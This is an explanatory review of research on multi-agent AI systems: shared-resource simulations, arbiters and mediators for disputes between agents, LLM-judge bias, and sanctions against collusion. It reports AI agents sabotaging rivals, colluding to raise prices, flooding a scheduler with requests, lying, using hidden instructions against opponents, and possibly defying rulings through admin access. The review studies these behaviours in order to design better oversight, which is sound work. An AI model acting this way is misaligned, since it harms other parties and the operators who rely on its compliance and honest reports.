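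Piatti and colleagues repeated the test with a shared pasture and a polluted river, using the same mathematics. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 53 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 percent and GPT-4-turbo with 40 percent. Most of the other models never succeeded, and several exhausted the resource in the first month. All these models are now well out of date, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

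Many groups apparently failed because they didn't work out the consequences of their choices. When asked on their own how much to harvest, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Those that did better on such questions also made the resource last longer. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, the resource lasted an average of four months longer.

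Conversation helped too. Without it, agents on the four most successful models overused the resource by 22 percent. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one of the better runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round (35 for the group) and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. In some runs the lake also shrinks. The table shows the results when agents could talk but not pass laws, with 40 runs for each type of lake.

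| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent left | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 20% | 0% |

The middle row, where capacity falls to 65, is the most informative. The lake then produces just enough over the whole run to feed all five agents if they save during the good rounds. They almost never managed this, and an average of only about 0.5 agents survived to the end. In the bottom row, five agents could not live on the catch alone, so some starvation was hard to avoid. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because agents then did not need a minimum catch to stay in the game. Rehm also tested several smaller models, not the strongest ones available.

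*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives every agent the same rights to the resource. A federation may instead let one agent draw first or draw more, so its agents could disagree about fair shares even when they agree on the sustainable total.

Agents short of resources do not always sabotage one another. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), the agents were five small models that earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every token (fragment of text) they generated. A model with S billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) used 0.015 × T × √S units of energy to generate T tokens, so a thousand tokens took 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. An agent with no energy shut down until another agent donated some. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds.

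When the researchers told agents to maximise their own energy, none donated. The three smallest models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones ran out of energy in every run. When told to maximise the group's total, the smaller models often donated to revive the larger ones, which wasted the most energy. One smaller model used 29 percent of its turns to donate and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. Under this goal, on average, every model spent more energy than it earned.

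Halving the number of available questions did not cause a general collapse. The three smallest models still lasted all 30 rounds when they were competing. In another test, agents could pay 10 units to make a question worthless to whoever answered it. Only one agent did this, four times. But sabotage used up the agent's turn, which could have earned it 200 units or more. In Anthropic's language experiment, by contrast, stopping the others was a direct way to finish the task. This difference in incentives may explain why agents fought in only one of the experiments, though the models were also very different.

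The competing agents in the Energy Society were less restrained in conversation. They more often advised several others to attempt the same question, which would make those agents split the reward, and some asked for donations for themselves. Hansen and colleagues ran each setting only five times and used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Are more capable models more peaceable?

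The GovSim results from 2024 seem to support this claim, since the models that reasoned best about the resource also preserved it longest. Anthropic's results on truces also seem to support it, with Mythos 5 doing far better than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. But developers also change how they train models to behave between generations, so better behaviour may not come from greater capability. Anthropic concludes that capability and behaviour can vary separately, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

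Agents that reason better can also help their group survive by sacrificing some of its members. In Rehm's harshest fishery, agents that could pass laws avoided starvation in 2.5 percent of runs. When Rehm let them reason at greater length, the share rose to 27.5 percent, but all 11 groups that avoided starvation did so by removing members.

Restraint is also not always a sign of good judgement. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Claude took as little as possible from what it treated as a shared supply, and went bankrupt. The simulation granted every request in full, and no agent's use affected anyone else. Claude may have been responding to a familiar story about overuse without checking whether it applied. The paper calls the result suggestive because the simulation contained no real dilemma.

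The most recent comparison, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), includes some of the strongest models of 2026. It placed teams of five agents in an orchard where a picked apple grows back only if others remain nearby. The agents couldn't communicate, but they kept notes over five trials in the same orchard. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer than teams of GPT-6 Sol or any of the other six models, but every team stripped it before a trial was over.

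Memory made Opus 5.5 less restrained. Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all its agents noted that saving apples didn't help because the others would eat them. Each agent had learned to distrust the others, even though they were copies of the same model. In theory, repeated play supports cooperation because agents can punish defectors, but an agent in this orchard could respond to a greedy neighbour only by eating faster. Guo and colleagues tested each model in only three versions of the game, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

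They also put one Opus 5.5 agent in a team with four agents running other models. The orchard disappeared as quickly as it did for teams of those other models, and Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow. In a second game, apples grew only if someone cleaned a river. Two of the other agents almost stopped cleaning. Opus 5.5 noticed that one of the others never cleaned, but it had no way to object and kept cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the one made up of Opus 5.5 agents. However, Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had in that team, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

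## How can a shared arbiter settle disputes, and where does it fail?

The Opus 5.5 agent that kept cleaning the river had nobody to complain to, but agents in a federation can take such a complaint to their arbiter. The operator decides how much freedom the arbiter has, and each procedure has different drawbacks and fails in a different way.

| Procedure | What the third party receives | What it does | Main cost | Typical failure |
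|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rule or lock | Requests, with each agent's rank or time of arrival | Applies a rule written in advance | Almost none per dispute | Ignores who needs the resource most |
| Mediation | Proposals, or authority to act for an agent | Suggests a compromise, or acts for agents that delegate | Several rounds of messages | An agent refuses to take part |
| Conventional arbitration | Evidence and arguments | Imposes any outcome it chooses | Preparing and reading the case | Agents exaggerate or stop bargaining |
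| Final-offer arbitration | One final offer from each agent | Imposes one of the offers | Preparing the offers | Both offers are poor |
| Referral to a person | A record of the dispute | Imposes an outcome or changes the agents' instructions | Delay and staff time | Cases pile up |

### Priority rules and locks

A priority rule ranks agents or tasks before any dispute arises. If finding faults ranks above forecasting, A gets the 70 units it asks for and B gets the remaining 30. Both agents can predict the result, so they have little to argue about. But A still goes first even when its work could wait and B's forecast is due. A also has no reason to ask for less than the most it might use.

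A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until the agent releases it. This stops two agents from overwriting the same file, but it can also halt work. Suppose agent A has locked the scheduler and is waiting for the database, while agent B has locked the database and is waiting for the scheduler. Neither can continue, which programmers call a deadlock. They usually prevent it by making every agent take locks in the same order or by letting locks expire.

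An arbiter can also serve whoever asks first. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) examines this rule in simulations where several agents may try to enter the same space. The order in which the agents' responses arrive can change who gets in, even if their intentions stay the same. Rejecting all conflicting requests removes this effect but may block useful activity. If the arbiter rejected both A's request for 70 units and B's request for 60, the machine would sit idle.

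Some systems use a fixed rule only for the most serious cases. In *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a smart home design, a command from the safety agent always overrides any conflicting command. A language model settles other conflicts, and if it fails, the system compares the agents' past performance. In a federation, an agent could exploit a safety rule like this by describing ordinary requests as safety matters.

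*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends either priority rules for each type of task or a separate agent that only handles conflicts. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, explains how to build such an agent in *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. Its arbiter stays inactive until another agent asks for a ruling, then looks up the relevant policy, applies it and sends back a decision. It settles competing claims on a resource by following a priority order. If agents have reached contradictory decisions, it compares their confidence scores, and if an action has broken a constraint, it tells the agents how to undo it. A person handles anything the arbiter can't resolve.

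AWS suggests storing the policies outside the arbiter so the operator can correct a bad one quickly. It also suggests tracking which pairs of agents clash most often, because they would benefit most from a better way of working together. AWS reports no tests of these recommendations. The confidence scores look like the weakest part for a federation, since an agent trying to win a dispute has a reason to overstate its confidence.

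### Mediators that suggest a compromise

A mediator collects proposals, suggests a compromise, and repeats this until the agents agree or the talks end. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a simulated power network. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared control of diesel generators and batteries. One agent's goal was to keep costs down by running the generators and discharging the batteries while electricity was expensive. The other's goal was to save fuel and charge the batteries for emergencies.

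The researchers compared direct talks, a mediator that was itself a language model, and a program that calculated compromises. In each round, the program took a weighted average of the two proposals, with more weight for an agent that had moved towards the previous compromise:

weight = distance of the agent's first proposal from the last compromise ÷ distance of its current proposal from the last compromise

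In the computing example, suppose A wants 70 units for itself and B wants A to have 40. The first compromise is 55, which is 15 units from each proposal. If A then lowers its request to 60, its request is only 5 units from that compromise, so its weight rises to 15/5 = 3 while B's stays at 1. The new compromise is (3 × 60 + 1 × 40)/4 = 55. A's extra weight offsets its concession, so A loses nothing by moving closer. The compromise can shift when agents settle several quantities at once, as they did on the power network.

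In the trials that Poudel and colleagues describe in detail, direct talks took five rounds and the mediator took nine. The program had not produced an agreement after ten rounds because one agent insisted on charging the batteries and the other on discharging them. The program then imposed its last compromise, acting as an arbiter rather than a mediator. Across 20 trials, the three methods led to similar settings on average, so mediation had little effect on the outcome. But the researchers had designed the agents to balance their own goals against the need to compromise, and agents in a federation might hold out longer.

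### Mediators that act for the agents

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied a mediator that can act for agents but can't force them to use it. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which A and B get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, and will defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent now has three options:

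| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so it is an equilibrium for both to delegate and get 3 each. Whatever B does, A gets at least as much by delegating as by defecting. The word "strong" in the paper's title refers to the stricter condition that no group of agents can gain by abandoning the arrangement together.

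The result depends on the mediator's threat to defect. If it cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, A could get 5 by defecting whenever B delegated, and B would stop delegating. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained mediators by trial and error. Agents refused to join some mediators that had learned only to maximise the group's total payoff. They solved this by also requiring the mediator to make joining worthwhile. The paper cites a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that a suitable mediator always exists when the agents are in identical positions. A and B have different tasks and needs, so the proof doesn't guarantee one for them.

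Even a well-designed mediator can't ensure cooperation. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and had the agents propose mediators and vote on which to use. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one. It reached 0.80 when agents could instead sign contracts that promised payments for particular actions.

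The weaker models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, averaged 0.24 with a mediator, compared with about 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some proposed mediators were also faulty. Delegation was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 percent of proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, and under a smaller share in the other two games. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, payoffs under mediation rose to 1.00.

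Each combination of models played only three times, and the agents under mediation had no shared history. The experiment also assumed that the mediator could make moves for agents and that contracts would bind them. An operator could satisfy the first assumption by letting the mediator submit computing requests for agents that delegate to it.

### Arbitration and the fallback it creates

In conventional arbitration, both sides present their cases and the arbiter can impose any outcome. An arbiter for A and B might read their arguments, check how much computing time each has used and then set the split.

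The option to appeal to an arbiter can change what two agents agree on, even if neither ever uses it. Suppose both expect a 50/50 ruling, and each would lose the equivalent of 5 units to preparation and delay if they appealed. Each then has a fallback of 45, so both prefer any split between 45/55 and 55/45 to an appeal. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. Without an arbiter, A's fallback was 20 and B's was 40, so A would have got only 40 units a day, 10 fewer than with the option to appeal.

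The agents will still appeal if they are too optimistic. If each expects the arbiter to award it 60 units, each has a fallback of 55. Satisfying both would take 110 units, more than they have to divide, so no deal is possible.

Uncertainty can make a deal easier. Farber and Katz (1979), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, studied disputes between unions and public employers, where arbitration often replaces strikes. Suppose appeals are free and both sides expect the same average ruling. The range of deals that both prefer to a ruling then has a width of

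½ × s² × (r_A + r_B),

where s is the standard deviation of the ruling, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and r is how strongly each side dislikes risk. If s is 10 units and r is 0.04 for both agents, the range is ½ × 100 × 0.08 = 4 units wide. Each agent would accept 48 units for certain instead of a gamble that averages 50. Adding the 5-unit cost of an appeal widens the range to anything between 43/57 and 57/43. But an agent that only maximises its average number of units has an r of zero, so uncertainty gives it no reason to settle.

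If appeals are free and the ruling is certain, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. The agents gain nothing by bargaining, and any deal they make matches the expected ruling. That deal ignores information only the agents have, such as A's knowledge that it could easily wait until Thursday. Farber and Katz expected unions and employers to learn to predict arbitrators' rulings. Agents with good records of past rulings might learn faster, and an agent running on the same model as the arbiter could rehearse its case.

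Arbitration also discourages bargaining if the arbiter tends to split the difference. Suppose A asks for 70 units, B offers it 40, and the arbiter always chooses the midpoint. A gets 55, but if it had asked for 90, it would have got 65. Both agents therefore do best by making extreme demands and refusing to compromise, since any concession moves the midpoint in the other side's favour. Bloom calls this "chilling" of negotiations the most serious objection to conventional arbitration.

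An arbiter's bias can be hard to spot because it affects negotiated deals as well as rulings. If A and B learn that the arbiter now tends to award A 60 units, their fallbacks become 55 and 35, and their deals shift by 10 units in A's favour. Farber and Katz show that a change in the average ruling moves the average deal by the same amount. An operator who compares average rulings with average deals will therefore see no difference and may wrongly conclude that the arbiter is fair. The operator would learn more by giving the arbiter test cases with known answers. Farber and Katz also advise against letting an arbitrator mediate first, because the discussions would reveal the likely ruling.

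Charging for appeals seems to encourage settlement. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Farber, Currie and colleagues, 1992), a laboratory experiment with human bargainers, found fewer disputes when disputes cost more. But a fee also makes small abuses not worth appealing. If an appeal costs B 5 units, A can take up to 5 units more than its fair share every day without giving B a reason to appeal. An operator could refund the fee to the winner, or let B combine a month of small losses into one appeal.

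### Choosing between two final offers

Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 as a remedy for extreme demands. Each side submits one offer, and the arbiter must choose one without changing it, so an unreasonable offer is likely to lose.

Suppose A and B believe that the arbiter's preferred share for A is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60 units, and that it will choose whichever offer is closer. B offers A 40 units. A has to weigh the size of its demand against its chance of winning:

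| A's final offer | Chance that it wins | A's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 47.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 50 |
| 70 | 25% | 47.5 |

A does best by asking for 60, and B's best reply is to offer 40. The procedure has ruled out a demand for 90 units, but the offers are still 20 units apart. An agent that dislikes risk would make a more moderate offer, winning more often but gaining less. In a study of wage disputes in New Jersey, Kong, Silveira and Tang found that risk aversion made a party more likely to win but left it in a weaker position overall.

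Evidence is mixed on whether final-offer arbitration works better than conventional arbitration. American public employers and unions appeared to settle more often under final-offer arbitration, but Farber and colleagues found that it led to at least as many disputes in the laboratory. Kong and colleagues found that conventional arbitration performed better in New Jersey. Arbitrators learned less from the parties under conventional arbitration, but their freedom to choose a suitable award mattered more.

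Arbitrators may also set their own terms instead of choosing between the parties' final offers. *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* examines disputes between established American telephone companies and new competitors in 23 states. Five states told arbitrators to choose between final offers, but allowed other terms if the offers were clearly unreasonable. In four of the five, arbitrators set their own terms on at least one of the three issues studied.

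If A and B disagree about storage as well as computing time, the arbiter can judge each issue separately or choose between complete packages. Critics worry that a party can hide an outrageous demand in a package of reasonable ones. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015) disputes this for two quantitative issues. In its mathematical model, each party's best strategy is to keep every part of its package reasonable.

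### Referring a dispute to a person

A person may be able to settle disputes that no arbiter could settle by weighing the agents' claims. When Anthropic's agents had conflicting instructions about which programming language to use, the answer depended on what the owner wanted. The owner could say which language to use and correct the instructions.

An appeal takes time, so the operator needs a rule for what happens while the agents wait. Suppose a person takes two days to decide, and A keeps 70 units a day until then. If A expects to get 50 a day after the decision, the delay gives it an extra 20 units a day, or 40 in total, while the appeal uses only 5. A would then benefit from starting a dispute it expects to lose. The operator could avoid this by splitting the units equally during the wait or by compensating the winner afterwards.

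Models might reduce the number of disputes people have to handle. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested them on disputes from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. If traders disagree about what happened, owners of a digital token vote on the answer. The answers from advanced models with controlled access to public information closely matched the final outcomes. This match doesn't show that the votes were right, and a dispute about what happened may be easier to settle than one about who deserves more.

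The study also found that unclear wording in a market's rules didn't predict whether the market would have disputes. Disputes tended to arise from late, changing or inconsistent reports. Clearer rules may therefore prevent fewer disputes than operators hope.

### Forty-five agents and one arbiter

Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 software projects for vulnerabilities. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent then ruled on whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran other agents that worked independently on assigned sections of the code.

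With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens, about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million. It could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to focus on each project's core code. About half of the group's findings were outside the core. When Anthropic counted only vulnerabilities in the core code, the two methods found a similar number per token.

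The two methods shared only 12 findings, and the group missed nine that the independent agents found. A group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 in total. Anthropic expects this kind of cooperation to overtake independent searching, partly because the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw.

The experiment provides little evidence of how good the arbiter was. Anthropic reports neither its error rate nor how the group would have done without it. If the arbiter accepted invalid findings, the total of 266 would be too high. It also had an easier job than an arbiter in a federation, because a reviewer can often check a vulnerability by trying to exploit it, while no similar test shows whether A deserves 55 units.

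### Models that favour their own work

Most evidence on models as judges comes from tests in which they compare answers to questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This is better evidence of bias than a judge choosing its own answer, which might be the best one.

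Some of this apparent favouritism may be guesswork. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to see how often the judge would choose that one. On average, this uncertainty explained 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. In one test, a small Llama model gave its own inferior answers 39 percent support, only 7 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

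When agents A and B keep returning to the arbiter, its random mistakes will sometimes help A and sometimes help B, but even a small bias towards A adds up.

A judge may also favour answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged pairs of answers that never included the judge's own. The same answers received on average 6.7 percentage points more support from same-family judges than from other judges, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, which accounted statistically for much of the effect. These models are now old, so newer judges may show a larger or smaller bias.

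If an arbiter had the same bias in the final-offer example, A's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 56.7 percent, and its average share from 50 to about 51.3 units. The gain is small on any one day, but A would receive it every day, and the agents' private deals would shift too.

Operators might try to prevent favouritism by hiding who wrote what, but test results are mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges rated selections rather than written answers, and self-preference disappeared when they didn't know the source. In the medical study, revealing the source slightly reduced the bias, so hiding it offered almost no protection. The results may differ because a model's writing style reveals its identity, while a selection carries much less style. If so, an arbiter should ask agents for figures and evidence in a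 fixed format instead of essays.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language-model judges favoured their own answers even when they had a list of requirements to check. The bias was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own, especially in coding tasks.

An operator can at least test an arbiter for self-preference bias before using it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) proposes comparing answers that models, rather than people, have rated equal in quality. Scoring the answers cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human assessors. A federation's operator could adapt this test by giving the arbiter equally strong claims from different agents.

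### Order, wording and persuasion

In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the order of the answers affected the judges' choices much more than model family did. Judges chose the first answer 77.8 percent of the time, and swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Judges choosing at random would change the winner at most half the time, so these judges must have been responding to position.

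Final-offer arbitration requires the arbiter to make this kind of comparison. If the arbiter chose the first offer 77.8 percent of the time, A could expect 55.6 units when its offer came first and 44.4 when B's did. The usual remedy is to ask the arbiter twice, with the order reversed the second time, and call a tie if the verdicts differ. This cancels the advantage of going first, but the judges in this experiment would have declared a tie in more than half of all cases. The operator would then need a fair way to break ties, such as tossing a coin or referring the case to a person.

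Small changes in wording can also affect an arbiter's decision. Chae and colleagues labelled selections of equal quality as the judge's own or as someone else's, without naming any model. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, even when the labels were false. An agent might therefore gain by presenting its claim as something the arbiter had previously suggested. The arbiter could guard against this by removing such remarks before it reads the claim.

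An agent can also lie. Anthropic tested how well models handle unreliable information by giving each one reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The models got no warning, but they could identify the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As that rate rose, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing a route stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

An arbiter for A and B may have a harder task because it hears from only two sources, and both have a stake in the outcome. If they contradict each other, it can't tell from that alone which one is lying. It needs evidence that neither agent controls, such as the scheduler's record of how much time each has used. It also needs protection from hidden instructions, which worked against opponents in the negotiation contest and might work just as well against an arbiter.

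Requiring a judge to give written reasons may do little to correct its bias, since Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning step by step reduces self-preference. Written reasons may still help a person or a second arbiter reviewing the case to check whether the facts support the ruling.

### Shared errors and panels

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the same project, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If A, B and the arbiter all run on one model, they may all misread a rule in the same way. A and B would then have no reason to raise a dispute, and the arbiter would miss the mistake even if they did.

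Panels of judges can correct errors that their members don't share. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel's error rate is therefore about 10 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single judge. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the panel's error rate is also 20 percent. An appeal to a second arbiter has the same limitation, since an arbiter running on the same model may repeat the first one's error.

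Mixing models on a panel should make their errors less similar, but it also makes the choice of members important. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, shifting a balanced panel toward some model families changed 18.5 percent of outcomes. An agent with a say in who joins the panel could use it to gain an advantage. Even the balanced panel agreed with two human assessors on only 57.1 percent of the cases where those assessors agreed with each other.

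If the arbiter is a panel of agents, each member should probably receive all the evidence. Anthropic tested groups of four agents that each held different facts and had to combine them to find the better of two options. Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models succeeded 17 to 36 percent of the time. Single agents with all the facts were almost always right.

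### Overload and defiance

Even a fair arbiter can fail if it receives more cases than it can handle. Anthropic observed this when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

If appeals are free, agents may flood an arbiter in the same way. A fee would discourage this, but it would burden agents with few resources more heavily. The operator could instead ration appeals, much as it could ration A's requests for 70 units. An arbiter that acts only on request avoids a lot of unnecessary work but misses problems that nobody reports.

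Agents may also ignore a ruling. An agent that expects to need the arbiter again has some reason to comply, because it wants future rulings to bind the others. This reason disappears if the agent expects to lose most cases or is about to shut down. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes a way to enforce rulings without relying on the loser to comply. Each agent has a certified identity and signs records of what it does. After a judgement, a program on a shared ledger checks the supporting evidence, records the outcome and changes the agent's permissions. An agent that doesn't provide valid records can't join later tasks.

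This is a proposed design, and it works only if agents can't get around the permissions. The agents in Anthropic's language experiment had administrator access to the shared machine, and an agent with that access could undo a ruling, so neither A nor B should have permission to change the scheduler's limits. If the agents must control the resource themselves, compliance depends on the penalties for defiance and on whether the other agents will help impose them.

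## Do rules, votes and sanctions change how agents behave?

Some human communities have enforced shared rules among themselves for centuries with little help from a state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests, Spanish irrigation systems and other long-lasting commons, and found eight features common to most of them. Three matter most for a federation of agents: the users, or monitors accountable to them, watch how everyone treats the resource; penalties start small and grow with repeated offences; and disputes go to a cheap local forum.

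### What human commons rely on

Monitoring took these communities very little effort. Where Spanish farmers took water in turns, the next farmer in line had a strong reason to notice if the current one ran over time. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who caught someone grazing too many cows kept half of the fine. A small first fine was usually enough because it reminded the offender that people were watching and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught. Valencia's water court still meets once a week outside the cathedral and hears cases without lawyers.

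A federation could monitor use even more easily, since the scheduler already records every unit of computing time that A and B take. But Ostrom's farmers had fixed identities, whereas an operator can copy, reset or rename an agent. Suppose a first offence brings a warning, a second a fine of 10 units and a third a fine of 30. If A gets a new name after each warning, it is never fined. If a reset erases A's memory, it can't learn from its last fine. If A has nine copies, the group can commit ten first offences without a fine, and perhaps cast ten votes on the next rule.

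The founding constitution of Emergence World, the simulated town, is meant to close this gap by making agents responsible for what they did under earlier versions, copies and names, unless the other agents agree to release them. Someone still has to trace the copies, so an operator might do better to apply penalties to the account that owns the agent.

### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. They couldn't exchange messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits and kept notes from round to round. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that agents in such a market tend to divide it, with each firm concentrating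 on one product.

The figures from that earlier study show why. Each product's price was 100 minus half of the total quantity sold. Suppose one firm can make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If they compete on both products, the equilibrium price of each is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns (70 − 40) × 60 = 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm an extra 356 a round, while customers pay higher prices.

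Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to remove this gain with a "governance graph", a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between statuses.

| Status | Consequence | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loses 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Several clean rounds, or a credit earned through them |
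| Suspended | Can't produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

Two programs apply the file without discretion. The Oracle checks each round's figures against fixed thresholds. It flags firms that change output together, firms whose output stays suspiciously similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that specialise. The Controller makes only the moves that the file permits and logs each one. Before every round, both firms read a notice with their status, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

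As with fines in the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty should deter collusion if its size times the chance of receiving it is at least equal to the extra profit from colluding. The lowest fine would be 35 percent of 1,800, or 630, so a firm that cares only about profit should stop dividing the market if it expects this fine in at least 56 percent of rounds.

The researchers ran the market 90 times without rules, 90 times with a prohibition on collusion in each firm's prompt, and 90 times with the governance graph. Each set of 90 runs covered six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the competitive equilibrium.

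| | No rules | Rules in the prompt only | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Compared with having no rules, penalties lowered the average collusion grade by a large amount, 1.28 times the typical spread between runs. Collusion fell in all six combinations, which would happen about 3 percent of the time if penalties made no difference. The prompt had no consistent effect. It lowered the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

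The threat of penalties rarely made firms follow the rules from the start, and the agents probably learned what the rules meant by breaking them. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

The experiment's main weakness is that the Oracle monitors the same concentration and specialisation that the grades measure. A firm could learn to stay below the thresholds while keeping prices high. On concentration alone, for example, one firm could hold about 77 percent of a product's sales and still qualify for relief. The fall in profits doesn't rule this out, because fines account for part of the fall.

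The notices also told firms to diversify, while firms with rules only in the prompt got no feedback on their performance. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the advice rather than the fines. Runs with notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The market also had just two firms, and nobody could dispute the facts, so the Controller had an easier job than an arbiter that has to decide whether A really needs 70 units.

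### Will agents pay to punish one another?

The Controller punished firms without using their rivals' resources. In a federation without such a program, agents would have to spend their own resources on penalties, and each would prefer to leave this to the others.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a common pot. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. If all seven belong to one group, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its owner, so each agent earns more by keeping it. But if every agent contributes all 20 tokens, each gets back 32.

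Before contributing, each agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away from it. The table shows the results for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
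|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
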